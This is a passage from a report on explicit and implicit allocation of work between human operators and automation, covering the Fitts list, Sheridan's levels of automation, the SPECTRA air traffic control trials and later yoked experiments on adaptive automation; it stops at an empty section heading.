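# Implicit and explicit allocation of activities between human operators and automation

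## The two modes and the terms needed to compare them

Some work passes back and forth between people and machines while it is under way. An airline pilot, for example, hands navigation to the autopilot for the cruise and takes it back before landing. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, use *allocation* to mean the assignment of an activity to a person or machine at a given moment. Allocation is *explicit* when a person deliberately assigns the activity. It is *implicit* when the system assigns it by its own rule, without an act by the operator. The mode affects who is responsible for the result and whether operators know who is doing what.

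In air traffic control, for example, two aircraft may be flying at the same altitude on courses that will bring them too close together in a few minutes, which controllers call a conflict. Either the controller or a computer could resolve it, say by turning one aircraft a few degrees and later sending it back to its route. Under explicit allocation, the controller decides that other traffic matters more and clicks to give the conflict to the computer. Under implicit allocation, the computer counts the aircraft in the sector and takes over the conflict once the count passes a limit.

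The aircraft may fly the same turn in both cases, but the controller's knowledge may differ. A controller who hands a job to the computer knows about the handover, whereas one whose computer takes the job knows only if the system gives a sign and the controller notices it. A change without a noticeable sign is *silent*. After a silent change, the controller may start to resolve a conflict that the computer is already resolving. If the computer silently returns a conflict when traffic thins, the result is worse, because nobody works on the conflict for a while.

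### From fixed lists to allocation that changes during work

Designers used to settle allocation once, before anyone used the system. The best-known guide is the Fitts list, from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. According to *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011), almost any study of the subject still begins with it. Six of its eleven statements cover abilities in which humans appeared to surpass the machines of the day: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. The other five cover abilities in which machines appeared to surpass humans: responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive work, storing information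 briefly and then erasing it completely, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

Fitts and his co-authors cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines might one day do, and several entries on the human side of their list are now out of date. But even an up-to-date list would be inadequate, because it would still assign each activity permanently to one party. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, points out that a person who is better at a function in general may be worse at it after long hours or under time pressure. His example is an airliner's lateral navigation (where the aircraft goes) and vertical navigation (how high it flies). Pilots usually handle both during takeoff, often give both to automation in the cruise, and may take back either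 one for the descent. A designer who had to fix the allocation for the whole flight would have four options, none of them practical: automate neither function, only the lateral one, only the vertical one, or both.

The idea of letting allocation change grew out of a similar frustration. Inagaki recounts that William Rouse and others, working on cockpit automation for the US Air Force at the University of Illinois from 1974, found situations in which the pilot and the computer each chose a reasonable course of action, but the two conflicted. Comparing their abilities did not help, since both could do the job acceptably, and Rouse asked why such a task should belong strictly to one of them.

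De Winter and Dodou still defend the list. They treat it as a theory of why designers automate, and observe that the more elaborate later models tend to cover narrow applications and that many have been tested only in the laboratory. Their defence does not solve the problem of timing. Comparing abilities can help a designer work out which activities a machine could take. But if either party could do an activity, such as resolving a conflict, someone or something has to decide *when* it passes from one to the other, and the comparison does not help with that decision.

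### Who starts the change, who consents and who knows

The word "implicit" tends to run together three questions that a designer can answer separately:

- Who starts the change?
- Must the operator consent to it?
- Does the system tell the operator?

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes CODA, a digital assistant for en-route air traffic controllers that has separate modes for allocating tasks. CODA deals only with non-critical tasks, such as a routine change of the transponder code by which radar identifies an aircraft; the controller always resolves conflicts. In Manual mode, the controller allocates every task. In Proactive-Light, the assistant recommends taking a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it takes the task, notifies the controller, and gives the controller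 a short time to veto the change.

Military researchers have proposed much the same gradation for crews supervising robotic vehicles. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) suggests that a system might ask permission to bring in automation, or announce that automation will start unless the crew overrides it. For some responses that protect the crew, the system would not need permission.

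| Arrangement | Who starts the change? | Must the operator consent? | Does the operator learn of it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Operator | The operator's own act settles it | Yes, by doing it | A pilot gives lateral navigation to the autopilot |
| Assisted explicit, with approval | System | Yes | Yes | CODA offers to take a code change and waits |
| Assisted explicit, with veto | System | No, but the operator can refuse in time | Yes | CODA takes the code change and the controller can reclaim it |
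| Implicit, announced | System | No | Yes | The computer takes the conflict between the two aircraft, sounds a tone and marks the pair on the screen |
| Implicit, silent | System | No | No | The computer takes the conflict and nothing noticeable changes on the screen |

In *assisted explicit allocation*, the system proposes or makes an allocation that a person can change or veto. The two implicit arrangements differ only in what the operator learns, so a designer can have the speed of a machine-made decision and still have the system inform the operator. CODA, for example, moves between its own modes by rule when measures of traffic, task load or the controller's mental state cross a threshold, and Veyrié and colleagues require the interface to signal every such move. Their design study, developed through three workshops with controllers, did not measure whether a busy controller notices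 the signals, and a change is still silent in practice if nobody notices its signal.

The scale that most researchers use for such differences is older. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying the remote control of underwater vehicles when they set out ten levels of automation. In the simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992, the levels run as follows:

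1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of possible actions.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
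10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

Levels 5 to 7 differ in the consent the computer needs. At level 5 it acts only if the person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person objects, and at level 7 it acts regardless. Levels 7 and 8 differ in notice. At level 7 the computer always reports what it did, while at level 8 it reports only if the person asks, which is hard to do about a change one does not suspect. Because the scale combines consent and notice in a single ranking, it cannot represent some real combinations, such as a person who willingly hands over a task and then is not told when the machine hands it back.

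Two aircraft systems illustrate the middle of the scale. The collision-avoidance system on airliners, as Inagaki described it in 2003, tells pilots to climb or descend and relies on them to fly the manoeuvre, which puts it at level 4. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system for combat aircraft is at level 6. It first warns the pilot to pull up, and if the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and flies the escape manoeuvre.

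Researchers disagree about whether a veto preserves human authority. Inagaki holds that a person keeps final authority only up to level 5, and that level 6 breaks the principle, common in aviation, that the human must have the last word. Veyrié and colleagues, however, count the veto as one of the ways CODA preserves the controller's authority. A veto is close to approval if the controller has time to read the notice, but a controller who is too busy to respond gets the same outcome as under implicit allocation, and a system is often most likely to step in when the controller is busy.

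### Other names for the same arrangements

The terms "explicit allocation" and "implicit allocation" are rare outside a small literature. The terms *adaptable* and *adaptive* automation are more common. In current usage, as given by Veyrié and colleagues, automation is adaptable when the human initiates the change of allocation, adaptive when the system does, and hybrid when either may do so within set limits. Adaptable therefore corresponds to explicit, and adaptive corresponds roughly to implicit, because "adaptive" specifies only who initiates the change. For example, CODA's designers call the whole assistant adaptive, including the mode in which it must wait for approval.

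Older texts require more careful reading. Inagaki uses "adaptive" for any scheme that has criteria for moving work between human and machine, and treats who decides as an open question within adaptive automation. He uses the wider term *dynamic allocation* for any allocation that changes during operation. In his example, a controller orders a crew to land on a different runway that lacks the equipment for an automatic landing, so the pilots have to switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. The allocation is dynamic because it changed in flight, but he does not count it as adaptive because no criterion of workload or performance prompted the change. It is also explicit, because the pilots made the switch themselves.

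Other papers distinguish *human-initiated* from *machine-initiated* (or computer-initiated) invocation, and Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, treats the decision about when to invoke automation as a separate design choice. In robotics research, *Grip-that-there* uses "explicit" and "implicit" much as this report does, with explicit techniques leaving agency with the user and implicit ones drawing on the efficiency of automation. Greenstein and Revesman (1986), in *Two Simulation Studies Investigating Means of Human-Computer Communication for Dynamic Task Allocation*, had earlier applied the same words to *communication*. In implicit communication, the computer learns what the human plans to do from a model of that person's strategy. Their distinction concerns how the computer gets its information, and a system of either kind could leave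 the allocation to a person.

When operators planning a mission define the conditions under which automation will later start, the arrangement fits none of these labels neatly, although Parasuraman and colleagues count it as adaptable automation. The operator chose the rule and can be held accountable for that choice. But when the conditions arise, the system makes the change without any act by the operator, and an operator who has forgotten the rule may be as surprised as if a designer had written it.

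These terms all concern *trading* of control, in which one party at a time has the activity. They do not cover *sharing* of control, in which both parties work on the activity at once, as with power steering or a lane-keeping system that adds its own force to the driver's steering.

### Roles, tasks and functions

It also matters what is allocated. Jean-Michel Hoc and Serge Debernard, who studied cooperation between controllers and computers, distinguish roles, tasks and functions. A role is the part a person or machine plays in the work as a whole, such as controller or assistant. A task is a goal to reach under given conditions, such as keeping two particular aircraft apart. A function is an operation that can serve many tasks, such as calculating the turn that takes one aircraft safely behind another.

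Handing over a whole task works well only if both parties divide the work into tasks in the same way. Suppose two aircraft are in conflict and a third nearby limits which way they can turn. The controller may see one problem involving all three aircraft, while the computer lists conflicts as pairs. If the computer then takes over the conflict between the first two, it takes over something that the controller's plan does not treat as a separate task.

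*Function delegation* requires less agreement. The controller defines the problem and outlines a solution, such as having this aircraft pass behind that one, and the machine works out the angle and timing. Hoc and Debernard specify that the person must delegate explicitly and give the machine the picture of the task within which it is to work. Implicit allocation lacks this step, so a system that takes on work by its own rule must rely on a division into tasks that its designer made beforehand.

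### What can go wrong for the operator

Four terms from human factors recur in comparisons of the two modes. *Situation awareness* is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, including who is doing what. In the opening example, a controller who can see both aircraft still lacks situation awareness if they don't know that the computer is responsible for resolving the conflict.

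*Workload* is the demand that tasks place on an operator relative to what the operator can handle. Automation can increase it at a bad time. Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of pilots who must reprogram the flight computer in the last minutes of a descent because air traffic control has changed the runway.

An operator makes a *mode error* when they mistake the automation's current state and take an action that would suit a different one. For example, a controller might turn an aircraft without realizing that the computer is already turning it. Veyrié and colleagues limited CODA to three modes partly because more modes would raise the risk of this confusion.

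*Complacency* is checking a machine's work too little. It can increase as the machine becomes more reliable. Parasuraman and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose which enemy unit to engage and with which friendly unit, while an aid gave advice that was right either 80 or 60 percent of the time. When the aid recommended a wrong choice, the accuracy of participants' decisions fell sharply, especially with the more reliable aid. That aid was wrong less often, so participants had less reason to look for errors. Accuracy did not drop in the same way when the aid only supplied information and left participants to rank the options.

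Inagaki writes in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* that people working with such machines often suffer from problems such as loss of situation awareness, complacency, and surprise at what the automation does. Parasuraman and colleagues describe the choice between the two modes of allocation as a tradeoff between workload and unpredictability. If the operator decides each handover, the system is more predictable, but the operator has one more thing to do, possibly at the worst time. If the system decides, the operator is spared that work, but the system may do something the operator did not expect, with some loss of situation awareness as a result. Several simulation studies had found no such loss by 2007, though Parasuraman and colleagues thought it unclear whether that would hold in practice.

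## The air traffic control trials that compared the two modes

In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Valenciennes in France built a simulator called SPECTRA, in which professional air traffic controllers and a computer shared the work of resolving conflicts between aircraft. In the first version, the same controllers worked under both explicit and implicit allocation, as the researchers called the two modes.

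French en-route airspace is divided into sectors, each with two controllers. The planning controller agrees with neighbouring sectors how aircraft will enter and leave. The radar controller watches the aircraft inside the sector, looks for conflicts, and tells pilots to change heading or level. When traffic becomes too heavy, the control centre splits the sector in two. Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation between Humans and Machines*, explain that splitting had reached its limit, because smaller sectors need more coordination between them and make conflicts harder to resolve. They proposed giving the radar controller a computer that could take over some of the conflicts.

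### What the computer could take

The computer was SAINTEX, an expert system designed for night traffic. At night, flights cross a French sector in a straight line from an entry beacon to an exit beacon, whereas by day they follow routes through several beacons. SAINTEX projected the straight lines forward, found pairs of aircraft that would come too close, and sorted these conflicts into those it could resolve and those it could not. Its first version could resolve only conflicts between two aircraft in level flight, and only by turning one of them. It sent the turn instruction at a time it had calculated, and directed the aircraft back to its original course once the conflict had passed.

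The researchers called a conflict *shareable* if SAINTEX could resolve it. *Coopération Hommes-Machines dans les procédés complexes*, the lead researcher's doctoral thesis (Lemoine Pacaux, 1998), adds two restrictions. A conflict was not shareable if any other flight interfered with it. SAINTEX also handled each conflict it took from diagnosis to final order, so that the controller would not have to keep track of a partly delegated job. Both modes could therefore only relieve the controller of easy conflicts, which could free some time for the difficult ones.

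In the explicit mode, the controller was initially responsible for every conflict. The screen showed shareable conflicts in a special colour. The flight strip, the record of one flight's plan, showed the turn SAINTEX proposed and the latest time SAINTEX could order it. A controller who felt overloaded selected a conflict and transferred it to SAINTEX. The controller could reverse this decision, but could not transfer a conflict after its deadline had passed.

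In the implicit mode, a program continuously estimated the demands of the controller's tasks. As long as the estimate stayed below a set maximum, the controller kept the conflicts. When it rose above the maximum, the program gave SAINTEX the shareable conflict with the nearest deadline. The controller could not take the conflict back or give orders to the aircraft involved. SAINTEX displayed its solution on the strips, which gave controllers a visible sign of each transfer, but Lemoine and colleagues report no measure of whether busy controllers noticed it.

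The rule was cruder than the researchers wanted because it measured the demands of the traffic, not the controller's workload. A tired controller and a fresh one handling the same traffic would have got the same help. The researchers had considered Greenstein and Revesman's idea of predicting what the operator would do next, but judged it hardly feasible at the time.

### Version 1: better safety scores for the mode controllers liked less

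Nine qualified controllers, all men, worked an imaginary sector three times, each time with a different traffic scenario. They worked first without help, then with explicit allocation, then with implicit allocation. The researchers set out to overload them, with 40 to 50 aircraft an hour and about 20 conflicts. Six civil aviation engineers also took part. They had little experience of a real control room, and Lemoine Pacaux calls them trainees.

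The trials measured safety by dividing the number of air-misses, in which a conflict went unresolved and the aircraft came too close, by the number of conflicts. The qualified controllers did worst without help and best with implicit allocation. Lemoine Pacaux attributes this advantage to the extra time implicit allocation gave them to supervise the traffic as a whole and refine their own solutions.

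For workload, the researchers used the Task Load Index (TLX), a standard questionnaire. After each run, a controller rates six aspects of the work: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and stress. The controller then goes through all fifteen possible pairs of these aspects and picks the one in each pair that mattered more. If D is the rating of an aspect, from 0 to 1, and C is the number of times the controller picked it, then:

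workload = (C₁D₁ + C₂D₂ + … + C₆D₆) / 15

Eight of the nine qualified controllers rated the run without help as the most demanding. Four found the workload lower with implicit allocation than with explicit allocation, and four found the opposite.

The qualified controllers nevertheless preferred the explicit mode. They acknowledged that implicit allocation was more effective and that allocating conflicts themselves was extra work, but they found it frustrating that they couldn't take a conflict back from SAINTEX, especially if its solution was not the best one. They also pointed out that they would be legally responsible for any error. The trainees scored better with explicit allocation but preferred implicit allocation, because it spared them from allocating conflicts. Each group preferred the mode in which it performed worse, so choosing a mode by user preference would have given both groups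 the less safe one.

### How far to trust the safety result

Lemoine and colleagues plot the safety scores but report no statistical test, and each run had so few conflicts that a single air-miss changed its score by about 0.05. A more serious weakness is that everyone did the implicit mode last, when they had the most practice with the simulator, and Lemoine Pacaux warns that the design did not remove the effect of practice. But the two hours of training beforehand were all in the explicit mode, which should have favoured that mode. Practice is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the trainees, who did the runs in the same order, did worse in the last run than in the one before.

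The amount of work SAINTEX received is another possible explanation. Lemoine and colleagues calculated the share of conflicts that went to SAINTEX in each run and found that safety improved as the share rose. The trainees' results fit this pattern, since Lemoine Pacaux explains their better scores in the explicit mode by the larger number of conflicts they could give to SAINTEX. The number of conflicts SAINTEX gets may therefore matter more than who allocates them. To find out, researchers would have to hold the number constant and vary only who allocates them. If the number turns out to be what matters, a designer could get much of the benefit of implicit allocation by encouraging controllers to delegate more.

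### The case that explicit allocation overloads the controller

Lemoine and colleagues concluded from version 1 that allocating tasks in the explicit mode increases the operator's workload. Their ratings do not support this as a general finding, because they were evenly split between the modes. Allocation may still have been a burden, because the TLX total combines different kinds of strain, and the effort of choosing and transferring conflicts in the explicit mode could have been offset by the stress of losing control of aircraft in the implicit mode. The six separate ratings might have shown whether this happened, but Lemoine and colleagues report only totals.

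A better argument concerns the kind of work that allocation involves. A radar controller's job is tactical, dealing with conflicts that are developing now. To allocate well, the controller must also predict which conflicts are coming, judge whether there will be time for them, and hand some over before SAINTEX's deadline. The planning controller already does much of this strategic work, because flights reach the planning controller first and part of the job is to keep the radar controller from being overloaded. In the explicit mode of version 1, the radar controller had to do both the tactical and the strategic work.

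The implicit rule had a related weakness, because it reacted only to the present. Suppose that a controller with time to spare starts to resolve a shareable conflict, and a few minutes later a conflict appears that SAINTEX cannot handle. The controller is now overloaded, but the rule could not assign SAINTEX a conflict that the controller was already resolving. To prevent the overload, the rule would have had to predict the second conflict and assign the first one to SAINTEX while the controller still seemed to have time for it.

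### Version 2: a second controller and a planner

The second version of SPECTRA dealt with both problems. It added the planning controller and a planner called PLAF (from the French for "allocation planning") that predicted when the radar controller would be overloaded. The researchers also extended SAINTEX to handle some conflicts between an aircraft in level flight and one that had to climb or descend, by ordering the change of level earlier.

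PLAF used the flight plans to list the tasks the radar controller would face, such as accepting a flight from the previous sector, turning an aircraft, returning it to its route, or monitoring a conflict. For each task it recorded the earliest start, the deadline, the duration, and whether SAINTEX could do it instead. The durations came from trials with professional controllers. PLAF's predictions were based on the assumption that a person does one demanding task at a time without interruption. It predicted an overload whenever a group of tasks needed more time than there was between the group's earliest start and its latest deadline.

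Suppose three tasks, lasting two minutes, ninety seconds and one minute, all have to be done between 10:00 and 10:04. Together they take four and a half minutes, which is thirty seconds too long. If the one-minute task is a shareable conflict, PLAF can give it to SAINTEX, and the other two then fit. If none of the tasks is shareable, PLAF can only warn the controllers to reduce the load in some other way.

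The researchers compared two forms of allocation with working without help. In the explicit mode, all conflicts started with the radar controller, and either controller could give shareable conflicts to SAINTEX. In the assisted explicit mode, PLAF made the first allocation, and only the planning controller could change it, though the radar controller could ask for a change.

| Version and mode | Who allocates a shareable conflict? | Who can change the allocation? |
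|---|---|---|
| Version 1, explicit | The radar controller | The radar controller |
| Version 1, implicit | The program, when task demand exceeds the maximum | Nobody |
| Version 2, explicit | Either controller | Either controller |
| Version 2, assisted explicit | PLAF, on the basis of predicted overload | The planning controller |

Three pairs of qualified controllers took part over three weeks at the control centre in Reims, France. They worked a sector that combined nine of the centre's real ones, with more traffic than the rules would have allowed in reality. Each scenario lasted about 90 minutes and contained about six shareable conflicts and thirty that SAINTEX could not take. This time the researchers balanced the order of the conditions. Each pair worked in all three, each condition came first for one pair, and each condition was used once with each scenario.

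Lemoine Pacaux counted the occasions on which aircraft came closer together than the rules permit:

| Condition | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Explicit | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Assisted explicit | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Every pair made fewer errors with SAINTEX than without it. The evidence that assisted allocation is safer than explicit allocation is much weaker, consisting of three errors, one from the first pair and two from the second. The third pair did equally well in both modes. Each pair had different traffic in each condition, which could easily explain differences this small.

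Fuel use and flight times hardly differed between the two modes, and the TLX workload ratings showed no usable pattern. Lemoine Pacaux suggests that there were too few participants, or that they had not learned to use the questionnaire properly. She also suggests that SAINTEX may not have lowered the controllers' workload at all, because they spent the time it saved on tasks they would have neglected under pressure.

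### More planning, but perhaps less oversight

The researchers also recorded what the controllers said to each other as they worked, and classified each remark by the mental activity it revealed. Each run produced about 600 remarks. With more assistance, the controllers seemed to plan more and react less. Sorting flight strips, which controllers do to organize upcoming work, made up 11 percent of the actions they mentioned when they worked without help, 16 percent in the explicit mode and 19 percent in the assisted mode. Decisions prompted by something that had just caught their attention fell from 21 percent without help to 14 and 15 percent in the two modes with help. Cooperation between the two controllers seemed easier in the assisted mode, where they talked more about goals and less about communication itself.

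These percentages describe what the controllers said, and a controller may plan without saying so. The shift towards planning is still plausible because it appears in several measures and because SAINTEX and PLAF both gave controllers early information about conflicts.

The effect on situation awareness is less clear. Remarks in which controllers worked out what was happening made up 22 percent of all remarks in the explicit mode, but 17 percent in the assisted mode, the same as without help. Lemoine Pacaux thinks that controllers who had to allocate conflicts themselves needed a fuller picture of the traffic. These controllers also seemed to take more account of what SAINTEX was doing when they chose their own orders. However, they used more orders to resolve a conflict, which somewhat increased fuel use and flight time.

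The drop in the assisted mode could mean that the controllers understood the traffic with less effort, or that they understood it less well. Lemoine Pacaux leans towards the first explanation but says that no result shows the controllers were managing the overall traffic properly in that mode. SAINTEX handled only isolated conflicts, so only the controllers could have been doing this. Stopping the simulation and asking them about the aircraft on their screens could have distinguished the two explanations.

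### Responsibility for conflicts that someone else allocated

Controllers criticized SAINTEX more when they had a part in allocating its work. Disagreement accounted for 13 percent of the radar controllers' exchanges about the machines in the explicit mode, where they could allocate conflicts, and 4 percent in the assisted mode, where they could not. The research team suggested that controllers criticized the machine more when they felt more responsible for the allocation. On this interpretation, radar controllers felt less responsible for conflicts that PLAF and the planning controller had allocated.

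The planning controllers' results fit the interpretation less well. In the assisted mode they alone could change an allocation, yet disagreement fell among them too, from 7 to 3 percent. Perhaps PLAF's allocations were sensible, or perhaps people look less critically at an allocation already in place than at one they have to make. The researchers also inferred responsibility from what controllers said while working, which is only an indirect sign of it.

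Lemoine Pacaux takes the smaller number of disagreements as a sign that controllers accepted the aids. But she also cites a 1988 finding by Roth, Bennett and Woods that people who take an active part in a machine's work get better results with it than people who passively serve it. A radar controller who no longer objects to the machine's solutions may have good reason to trust them, or may have become complacent. Radar controllers in these trials said they kept checking what SAINTEX did, just as they check the automatic systems they already use, which is some evidence against complacency.

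### Whether the planning controller can supervise the allocation

All the radar controllers preferred to leave allocation to the planning controller, who had more information, had it earlier, and perhaps had more time. The planning controllers also seemed able to judge when the radar controllers needed help. Every five minutes, both controllers rated the radar controller's workload on a seven-point scale. The planning controller's ratings were somewhat too high and rose somewhat too early, but otherwise followed the radar controller's own. These errors are fairly harmless for someone who has to allocate work in advance.

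However, the planning controller's job was unusually easy in the simulator, which had no neighbouring sectors to negotiate with, no military zones to avoid and no bad weather. Lemoine Pacaux acknowledges that the trial did not show whether a planning controller with a normal workload could also supervise allocation. A busier controller might not have had time to use the veto.

PLAF's own screen, between the two workstations, displayed the predicted traffic, conflicts and overloads, and so showed the reasons for each allocation. The controllers found it too dense to read in the time they had. Only one radar controller in three took the time to look at it. Two planning controllers in three used it to see conflicts and traffic trends, but did not base their allocation decisions on it. The planning controllers gave SAINTEX a conflict if the radar controller was overloaded and SAINTEX's solution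 worked without causing a new conflict.

Controllers found SAINTEX itself easier to predict. The designers could have refined its solution as the aircraft approached, but they showed it early and left it unchanged, even if it was not the best, so that controllers could plan around it. Radar controllers said afterwards that they had not read the proposals, because their training had taught them roughly what SAINTEX would do.

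### Whether the team was right to give up implicit allocation

Version 2 had no purely implicit mode. Lemoine Pacaux judged the implicit mode of version 1 effective but inadequate, because it seemed to make controllers lose control of the situation. The team replaced it with one in which a person could always change the allocation. The team's preference for avoiding purely implicit allocation is therefore based on version 1.

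Version 1 changed two things at once, because the controller started each transfer and could reverse it in the explicit mode but could do neither in the implicit mode. The qualified controllers complained that they could not reverse a transfer, so their dislike is weak evidence of how they would have felt if the system had started the transfers but let them take conflicts back. That arrangement would be assisted explicit allocation. Version 2 tested something like it, but also added a prediction of overload and gave the veto to a second person, so its results cannot show which of these changes helped.

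The trials give a good reason not to lock controllers out of conflicts for which they are legally responsible. They do not show that it is unsafe for a system to start the transfer, and the qualified controllers' safety scores suggest the opposite. The trials also provide no evidence about silent changes.

A decade after the first trials, two members of the team, Hoc and Debernard (2003), identified a flaw that affected both modes. In *Conception de la répartition dynamique d'activités entre opérateur humain et machine*, they concluded that the machine had divided the traffic into problems badly, which interfered with the controllers' own understanding of the situation. SAINTEX determined which conflicts were shareable whether a person or a program then allocated them, so changing the allocator could not have fixed the flaw. Hoc and Debernard turned instead to function delegation, in which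 the controller divides the traffic into problems, and the team built its next simulator, AMANDA, on that principle.

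## Later experiments on who should start a change of allocation

The SPECTRA trials could not show whether controllers were safer because a program allocated the conflicts or because SAINTEX received more of them. Later experiments held the amount of automation constant but were less realistic, since most of them tested students on simplified tasks for an hour or two.

### How experimenters measure awareness

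The SPECTRA team inferred situation awareness from what controllers said to each other. The *freeze probe* measures it more directly. The experimenter stops the task without warning, hides the displays, and asks the operator what the displays had shown or what will happen next. The operator has to answer from memory, and the score is the share of correct answers. The interruption makes the method unusable in real operations, and *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) describes a search for measures that do not disturb the operator.

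Experimenters can also ask questions while the work continues. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) had participants supervise an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle on a simulated reconnaissance mission. Radio messages asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were enemy troops in a certain sector. In a baseline experiment, 16 participants answered an average of 2.67 out of 4 questions correctly, regardless of how hard their other tasks were. Guessing would have produced an average of 2, so there was little room for differences to appear.

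The same experiment included a more sensitive measure, *change detection*. Eight times in each five-minute mission, an icon on the map jumped two grid squares, and participants pressed the space bar if they noticed. They caught 35 percent of the jumps that occurred while they were identifying targets, but only 13 percent of those that coincided with a flashing status bar elsewhere on the screen. The 35 percent combines a rate of 42 percent with few targets and 28 percent with twice as many. An operator who misses a moving icon this often could easily miss a small sign that the allocation has changed.

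A third method is to make the automation fail and record whether the operator notices and recovers. This comes closest to measuring what awareness is for. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges*, reviewed the research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and found limited evidence that changing the allocation during work helped operators recognize and recover from failures.

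None of these methods necessarily tests whether operators know which tasks they are doing and which the computer is doing. An operator could recall every instrument reading and still be wrong about whether the computer was steering. In these experiments, "better situation awareness" usually means better knowledge of the displays.

### What a yoked design separates

Suppose Anna can switch on an autopilot whenever she likes, and does so after two, five and nine minutes. Ben does the same task, but his autopilot comes on at the same times as Anna's, whatever he does. Experimenters call Ben the *yoked* partner of Anna. Both receive the same amount of automation, so that amount cannot explain a difference in their results.

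The two remaining differences are that Anna can time the help to suit her needs and that she has the extra work of deciding when to use it. She should do better than Ben if the good timing helps her more than the extra work hinders her, and worse if it helps her less.

Experimenters can test a system's rule in the same way. If a program switches Anna's autopilot according to her brain activity, neither she nor Ben has to decide when to switch, so any advantage she has over him must come from the program's timing.

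### Switching by brain signals and switching by hand

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006) ran both kinds of yoked experiment in *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. NASA hosts a manuscript version, *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, which gives the details. Each experiment began with 40 students, and the researchers analysed data from 36 of them.

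The students did three tasks at once, modelled on a pilot's work. They used a joystick to keep a circle on cross hairs, switched pumps to hold two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons, and watched four gauges for readings that an automatic system had failed to correct. Only the joystick task passed between person and machine. After each of three 15-minute trials, the screen went blank and the students reported the readings of five other instruments. One was an autopilot indicator, but it followed a script like the others, so even this question did not test whether students knew if they or the machine had the joystick task.

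In the first experiment, a program measured the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It calculated an engagement index by dividing the strength of beta waves by the combined strength of the slower alpha and theta waves. To keep engagement steady, it switched the joystick task between manual and automatic control. In the second experiment, students pressed the space bar to automate the task for ten seconds. Half the students in each experiment were yoked partners, whose task switched on the same schedule as another student's.

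| Who or what switched the task | Joystick error | Fuel error | Failures detected | Instruments recalled | Workload (TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's brain signals | 29.8 | 159.8 | 87% | 68% | 58.6 |
| Nothing the student did (yoked to the brain-signal group) | 28.1 | 146.3 | 77% | 61% | 63.3 |
| The student, by hand | 33.6 | 182.8 | 89% | 64% | 73.5 |
| Nothing the student did (yoked to the manual group) | 27.2 | 127.7 | 82% | 71% | 60.5 |

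Students who switched by hand had 43 percent more error on the fuel task than their yoked partners and rated their workload 13 points higher. Both differences were statistically significant. The manual group had to monitor their own performance and decide when they needed help, which Bailey and colleagues concluded was an extra task.

The brain signals had less effect. On average, students whose own signals controlled the switching did not differ significantly from their yoked partners on any measure. However, some students' questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency. These students recalled fewer instruments than the others when the switches followed someone else's brain activity, but about as many when the switches followed their own.

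Bailey and colleagues compared the two experiments and found workload 20 percent lower with brain-signal switching than with manual switching. But the yoked partners of the manual group rated their workload at 60.5, almost as low as the 58.6 with brain-signal switching, even though their switches matched neither their wishes nor their state of mind. Most of the reduction may have come from not having to decide when to switch, in which case a much simpler rule than one based on brain activity could have produced it.

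The evidence on awareness is even weaker. The abstract of the 2006 article reports that students knew the instrument readings better with switching based on brain signals than with manual switching, but in the manuscript the difference (68 versus 64 percent) is not significant. Practice had a much larger effect. In the first experiment, recall rose from 50 percent after the first trial to 77 percent after the third.

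The manual condition was also an unusually poor form of explicit allocation. Each press turned on the automation for ten seconds, a length the researchers took from the average automated spell in the first experiment. Most students used automation only about 7 percent of the time, or roughly six presses per trial. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that a longer spell, or one whose length the operator could choose, might have worked better.

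They also found that students who pressed the button more often had more joystick error, and took this as further evidence that deciding whether to press it hurts performance. But the button was meant for students who felt their performance slipping, so those who were bad at the joystick task had more reason to press it.

### Operator control over longer sessions

An experiment that Sauer and colleagues published in 2012 gives a more favourable picture of operator control. Johnson (2025) discusses it in a review of the field in *Teaming With Technology*. After three hours of training, 36 participants spent four hours running a simulated industrial process, partly in quiet and partly in noise meant to cause stress. Some changed the automation themselves, while for others the system changed it in response to particular events or a drop in their performance.

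None of the three arrangements was clearly best for performance. Participants who had control managed the process more actively and were more confident. Those whose poor performance triggered the automation reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups.

These drawbacks cannot be a general effect of letting the system start the change, because the event-triggered group did not have them. Johnson suggests that people may experience a performance trigger as a correction, and may worry that the system will take over whenever they falter. People who could have recovered from a small mistake on their own have particular reason to resent the help.

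The results also conflict with Bailey's on workload, since operator control was no more burdensome here than event-triggered automation. This may be because the joystick task needed continuous attention, so even a brief decision about automation drew attention away from it, whereas a process operator can usually spare a few seconds.

### Suggesting a change or imposing it

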